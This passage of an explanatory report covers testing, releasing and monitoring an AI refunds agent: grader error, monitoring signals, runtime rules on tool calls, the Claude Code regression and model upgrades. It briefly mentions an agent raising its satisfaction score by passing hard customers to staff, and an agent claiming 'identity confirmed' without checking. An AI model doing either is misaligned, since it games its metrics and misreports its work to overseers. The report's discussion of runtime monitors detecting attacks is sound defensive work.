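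The bank measures satisfaction with a net promoter score, the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would advise against it. The card delivery agent scored 37 points higher than the first version, which could only search help articles and transfer customers, but 10 points lower than expert staff. An agent for overdue debts gained 40 points but stayed 23.6 below the staff. The difference between these two gaps is a reason to decide on each type of task separately.

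Variants that did better in tests before release also did better with customers. But Nubank used those tests to exclude unpromising variants, so nobody knows how the excluded ones would have done. Gupta and colleagues also note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff. The score would also be misleading for the refunds agent, because customers would probably be very satisfied with an agent that paid every claim.

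### Should tests or people approve a release?

Companies disagree about whether good test results are enough to put a change into live use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share who said they allowed some changes on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

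The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even with a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Readers and panel members chose to take part, so the sample wasn't random, and the two surveys had different participants. A larger share of participants had the final say on AI purchases in August (53%) than in July (44%), but the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. An earlier survey in the series, summarised by Machine Learning Times, had put the overall figure at two thirds. That summary describes firms releasing changes to their agents, whereas Plumb describes agents making changes themselves, so respondents may have understood the question differently. The surveys suggest growing caution among these readers but can't show a trend across companies.

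In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed customers in the previous year. One failure in the year was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure the share of releases that failed.

Supporters of automated release argue that code applies the same standard every time and works at night. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that uses test results to decide whether to release, wait or go back. Human reviewers miss many mistakes, as the planted errors showed. Making every change to an agent wait for a committee also leaves customers with known faults for longer.

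The strongest objection is that the grader may overrate harmful updates. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, in which a harmful update lowered an agent's performance by 0.10 and an update had to show a gain of at least 0.05 to be accepted. When the grader overrated updates by 0.25, harmful ones appeared to bring a gain of 0.15, and a rule that trusted the grader accepted at least one of them in 2,997 of the series.

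Correcting for the grader's measured error prevented this in the simulation, but with 5,000 observations per sample it also rejected between a quarter and half of the good updates. When Lonkar measured the grader's error on unrepresentative cases, the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every series. These simulations used invented numbers and did not test a real agent. They show that an automatic decision can be wrong nearly every time if nobody has checked the grader on representative cases.

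A person who sees only the same score can't correct that fault either. Human judgement helps when the person knows something the tests left out, such as a sale that starts tomorrow or a new fraud that another shop has reported.

Mistakenly stopping a good agent costs the shop extra staff time, but giving a bad agent more work harms customers, and some of that harm may be permanent. The refunds agent should therefore stop automatically, but a person should decide whether to raise its share of the work, and only after the evidence has met the written conditions.

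AWS recommends releasing later changes automatically when the risk is low, and having experts and business owners review them when it is high. Lonkar gives a wording change as an example of low impact, and access to sensitive data or financial actions as examples of high impact. But *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* found that well-meant additions to a model's instructions improved some behaviours and damaged others. The shop should therefore classify a change by the worst action it could influence, so a new greeting in the instructions of an agent that pays refunds still needs a person's approval.

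## Monitoring and retesting the agent in use

In full use, the refunds agent handles 20,000 requests a day, and nobody checks most of its decisions. Live requests, unlike sandbox tasks, don't come with correct answers, so the shop needs other ways to notice mistakes. It also needs a policy for deciding when a change makes its old test results invalid.

Methods for monitoring agents in use are immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that best practices and validated methods are only beginning to emerge. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. If the shop buys a monitoring tool, it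 should plant a few known errors to see whether the tool finds them.

### What to watch without an answer key

| Signal | What it detects | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly comparison of payments with orders | Double refunds, wrong amounts, missing identity checks | By the next morning | False claims that the agent believed; false statements to customers |
| Complaints, and decisions that staff reverse | Refusals of valid claims, confusing replies | Days to weeks | Customers who received too much or gave up |
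| Share of cases passed to staff | Tool failures, new kinds of request, an overcautious agent | Hours to a day | Mistakes the agent makes without hesitating |
| Cost and number of steps per request | Loops, repeated lookups, lost memory | Hours | Quick, cheap mistakes |
| Random sample of transcripts, read by experts | Any mistake an expert can recognise from the record | Days to weeks | Very rare failures |

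Comparing payments with orders takes little effort because ordinary code can check every request. The comparison should use the payment provider's statement, not the payment tool's log. In the sandbox, the tool failed to record payments whose confirmation was lost, so its log would not have shown the double refunds.

Complaints can reveal problems nobody anticipated, but Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and rarely explains what went wrong.

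If the agent handles 20,000 cases a day and normally passes 10% to staff, staff receive about 2,000, and that number typically varies by about 40 either way by chance. A rise to 2,200 would stand out within a day, but the cause could be a fault in the agent or a batch of broken kettles. A fall can also be a sign of trouble, because the agent may have started deciding cases it should pass on.

The shop can separate changes in the agent from changes in the requests by permanently keeping the comparison group from the gradual release, the random 1% of customers whom staff serve. With 200 requests a day in that group, the shop needs about two weeks to detect a four-percentage-point shift between the two approval rates.

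Experts also read 100 random transcripts a day, which takes about eight hours. If they find no wrong refunds in 30 days, the sample again confirms the bound of 1 in 1,000. If the rate of wrong refunds rises from 1 to 5 in 1,000, a week's 700 transcripts will contain 3.5 wrong refunds on average instead of 0.7. With an alarm set at three or more a week, the shop has a 68% chance of catching the rise in the first week, and a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks. By the end of that first week, the agent will have paid about 700 wrong refunds. Sampling gives a good estimate of the failure rate, but the shop needs faster signals to limit the damage.

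A model grader can sometimes speed this up. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human verdicts with many from a model. The method corrects the model's overall figure using the gap between human and model verdicts on the cases both graded. In an experiment where the questions became harder partway through, this shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate graders gave tighter estimates. The shop's own grader disagreed with people in 3.1% of trials, when only 1% were failures. At that error rate, the simplest form of the correction would add more noise than it removes.

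### Rules that follow the tool calls

Code can also check each tool call before the harness carries it out, by comparing it with the log of the conversation so far. For refunds, the shop writes this rule:

```
Before refund(customer, order, item, amount):

Block unless this conversation's log contains
  an identity check result: this customer confirmed,
    less than 30 minutes ago, not yet used for a refund
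  an order lookup result: this customer bought this item
    in this order for this amount

Flag for staff if
  the customer's email address changed in the past 24 hours
```

If the agent tries to pay before it has checked the customer's identity, the harness blocks the payment and reports the failed condition to the model. The model can then run the check and try again. This part of the rule is a hard limit that depends on the conversation history. People often change their email address for innocent reasons, so the condition on email changes only sends the case to staff.

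The rule relies on tool results because the agent could write "identity confirmed" without having checked. *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, and requires a new confirmation when the agent retries a failed action. An approval can also become outdated, so *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares it with the current state of the case when the agent acts. If staff have refunded the kettle in the meantime, the agent must not refund it again.

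Such checks needn't slow the agent down much. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied rules to the airline and retail tasks of tau²-bench. A typical check took less than a millisecond, and the average running time changed by less than 7%.

How well rules separate harmful runs from harmless ones depends on what the log contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from two public security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. They fed the records to MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules about order and time, without running an agent themselves. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, paid money, sent data out or operated a device.

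| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Attacks in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call. But a false alarm rate of 29.3% would give the shop about 5,860 false alarms a day, which would take 488 hours to read. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking actions.

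Most of the false alarms come from missing information. An AgentDojo user writes only one message, so the records contain no approvals, and the rules treat every payment as unapproved. A plain list of risky actions would flag the same runs. In the banking tasks, where payments are common, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they caught 16.5% of successful attacks and flagged 11.1% of harmless runs.

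A narrower rule did better than flagging every payment. It flagged only payments to recipients who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. False alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the reduction also held across 700 harmless runs by many models.

The shop chooses what to log. Kekatos and colleagues recommend twelve fields, including the time, the recipient, the source of each piece of information, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. None of the benchmarks they audited for these fields recorded real times. In the log, every correct refund follows an identity check, so the shop's blocking rule should rarely stop a legitimate payment.

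### How Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April |
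| Older reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper resumption | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 in final replies | Less verbose output | 16 April | 20 April |

In internal tests, Anthropic had found that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. It considered this a good trade, but users disagreed. The company made the setting more visible so that users could change it. Most kept the default, and Anthropic eventually restored the higher setting.

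The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after a long break. Because of a bug, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner, because the server could no longer reuse stored parts of the conversation.

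The faulty code got through several human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that ran a new conversation without a pause would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

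Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks, and its chosen evaluations showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit. Anthropic does not report the number of tasks or a margin of error, so chance may have contributed, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Even a suite with enough tasks to detect a drop of that size can miss it if they are the wrong kinds of task.

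Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. The company began investigating their reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Specific, reproducible examples eventually helped engineers find the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found.

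Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public. Whenever it changes the instructions, it will run a broad set of tests on each model and check what each line of the instructions does. Changes that might reduce quality will get longer trials and a gradual release. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a later test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

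The models hadn't changed, so a shop that retests its agent only after a model upgrade would have missed all three problems. The deletion bug would be particularly dangerous for refunds, because a customer may take two hours to reply and the agent could forget what it had already established. The shop therefore adds tasks with long pauses to its regression suite and watches for repeated lookups and rising costs.

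### Which changes require new tests

A retesting policy specifies in advance which evidence each change invalidates:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that still holds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | All results about the agent's behaviour | Proofs of the payment tool's limits; checks of the sandbox | The new version starts in the sandbox and repeats every gate |
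| Instructions, refund policy or memory settings | Results about behaviour; answer keys based on the old policy | The same | Staff correct the tasks, and the new version starts in the sandbox |
| A tool's internal code, with the same inputs and results | Proofs and tests of that tool | Results about behaviour in normal conditions | Engineers repeat the tool's proofs, the fault tests and the regression suite before release |
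| A tool's description, inputs or results | Tests of that tool and results about behaviour | Proofs of unchanged tools | The new version starts in the sandbox |
| Data, such as a new range of products | The claim that the tasks resemble live requests | Results for the old products | Staff write new tasks and approve each action for the new products |
| Users, such as customers in a new country | The live failure bound, if applied to them | Results for existing customers | Staff approve each action for the new group |

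Even a small edit to an agent's instructions can introduce a fault. In an invented example from Anthropic, an engineer shortens an agent's instructions by removing a line that forbids logging full responses. The line looks unnecessary because another safeguard already keeps labelled personal data out of the logs. Without it, however, the agent logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. Of the five checks, only the one written for full responses fails.

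The shop should also run the suite on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers don't always announce updates to the models they host. If results get worse on the same tasks and harness, the shop should ask the provider what changed, and treat the model as a new version if it can't rule out an update.

Many developers don't test systematically when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications whose developers replaced models. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added any test code. Some developers may have tested without recording it.

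An agent can also return to an earlier stage even if nothing has changed. The shop already has a rule for disclosures, and it adds one for wrong refunds during full use. If a week's sample contains three wrong refunds, experts read another 3,000 random transcripts, and staff approve every payment above 25 dollars during this check. If the larger sample contains more than seven wrong refunds, staff go back to approving all the agent's actions.

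### A model upgrade for the refunds agent

If the shop wants to switch to a better model from its provider, asking the new agent whether it follows the rules won't help. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same rules and memory and ran 5,760 tests in 12 regulated areas. Some but not all switches between models significantly changed the agent's decisions under pressure, yet every model reported full compliance.

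Engineers first rerun the sandbox tests on the new version, including those with tool faults and long pauses. They also give it notes that the old version saved, as *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends. If the old version wrote "ID ok" after an unfinished check but always checked again, the new one might take the note literally and not check again.

Both versions then handle the same 1,000 recorded requests:

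| | New version completes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version completes | 900 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 30 |

The completion rate rises from 92% to 95%, but the new version fails 20 requests that the old one completed. Researchers call these negative flips, and at full traffic there would be 400 a day. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict which cases will flip and, as its title indicates, found none that works everywhere. The shop therefore has to run both versions to find the flips. Some flips happen by chance, so it also runs the old version twice to see how many completions are lost when nothing has changed.

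Next, the shop looks for a pattern in the flips. *CASPER* (2026) builds on a proposal to track regressions by groups of similar cases, because single cases are too noisy and an overall score is too coarse. Suppose the 1,000 requests include 40 gift orders, where the buyer and the recipient are different people. The old version completed 36 of them and the new one completes 24, failing on 14 that the old version completed and completing 2 that it didn't. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 comparisons. The shop can change the instructions and start the new tests again or, if its gate allows conditional approval, let staff handle gift orders.

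The other gates follow as before, except that the old version, not the staff, handles most of the other requests during the gradual release. The reviewers' catch rate needs measuring again, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

Automatic monitors also need retuning when the agent's model changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor tuned on one small model scored 0.53 on another, where guessing would score 0.5, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It scored 0.89 after being retuned on the second model.

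The upgrade takes about 12 weeks if the sandbox, shadow running and human approval take a week each, and the steps at 1%, 5% and 25% take 20 days each to allow for late complaints. *AI Assurance* reports that providers retire models 12 to 18 months after general release. Retesting could take up a sixth to a quarter of that period, so the shop should start well before the provider retires the old version, which is also needed for a rollback.

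### From an incident to a regression task

When the agent makes a mistake in live use, the shop turns the case into a permanent test:

1. Save the transcript, the agent's version and the state of the database before the first message, and replace personal details.
2. Run the same version on the case repeatedly, to see how often it fails.
3. Write the correct outcome and the graders, and confirm that they fail the recorded mistake and pass a correct solution.
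4. Add variants with other products, amounts and wording.
5. Repair the agent, rerun the whole regression suite, and keep the new tasks in it.

Engineers need the failure rate from step 2 to know whether the repair worked. An agent that mishandles a case 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 trials in a row without any repair. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate has fallen below 5%, engineers need about 59 trials without a failure.

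When the repair is in a tool, engineers can test it without running the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that replays the model's recorded tool call but runs the tool with new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, the tool paid a refund equal to the order's identification number. In all six, the faulty code failed the tests built this way and the repaired code passed. If the tests had also replayed the tool's old result, both versions would have failed, because the new code would never have run.

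However, the incidents were invented for the study and used simulated models, and each recording covers only one input. The repair for the refund incident capped refunds at a fixed amount. The shop's 100-dollar cap would stop a 1,187-dollar refund for order 1187 but allow an 87-dollar refund for order 87. Such tests also can't show whether the model will make the same bad call again. Finding that out requires new trials with the model running.

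A suite made only of past failures can't estimate the live failure rate, because it contains too many of the cases that went wrong and none of the problems nobody has noticed. Suppose the shop's requests fall into three groups, and the tasks in the suite are typical of their group:

| Kind of request | Share of live requests | Share of the suite | Failure rate before repair | Failure rate after repair |
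|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 94% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Discounted orders | 5% | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| Gift orders, whose failures nobody has reported | 1% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall, in live use | | | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Overall, in the suite | | | 18.2% | 1.1% |

Before the repair, the agent's failure rate on the suite is more than five times its true failure rate. After the repair, its rate on the suite is less than half the true rate, and most of the apparent improvement comes from the suite's large share of discounted orders. The shop should use the suite to check that old faults haven't returned, and use the random sample of transcripts to estimate the live failure rate.
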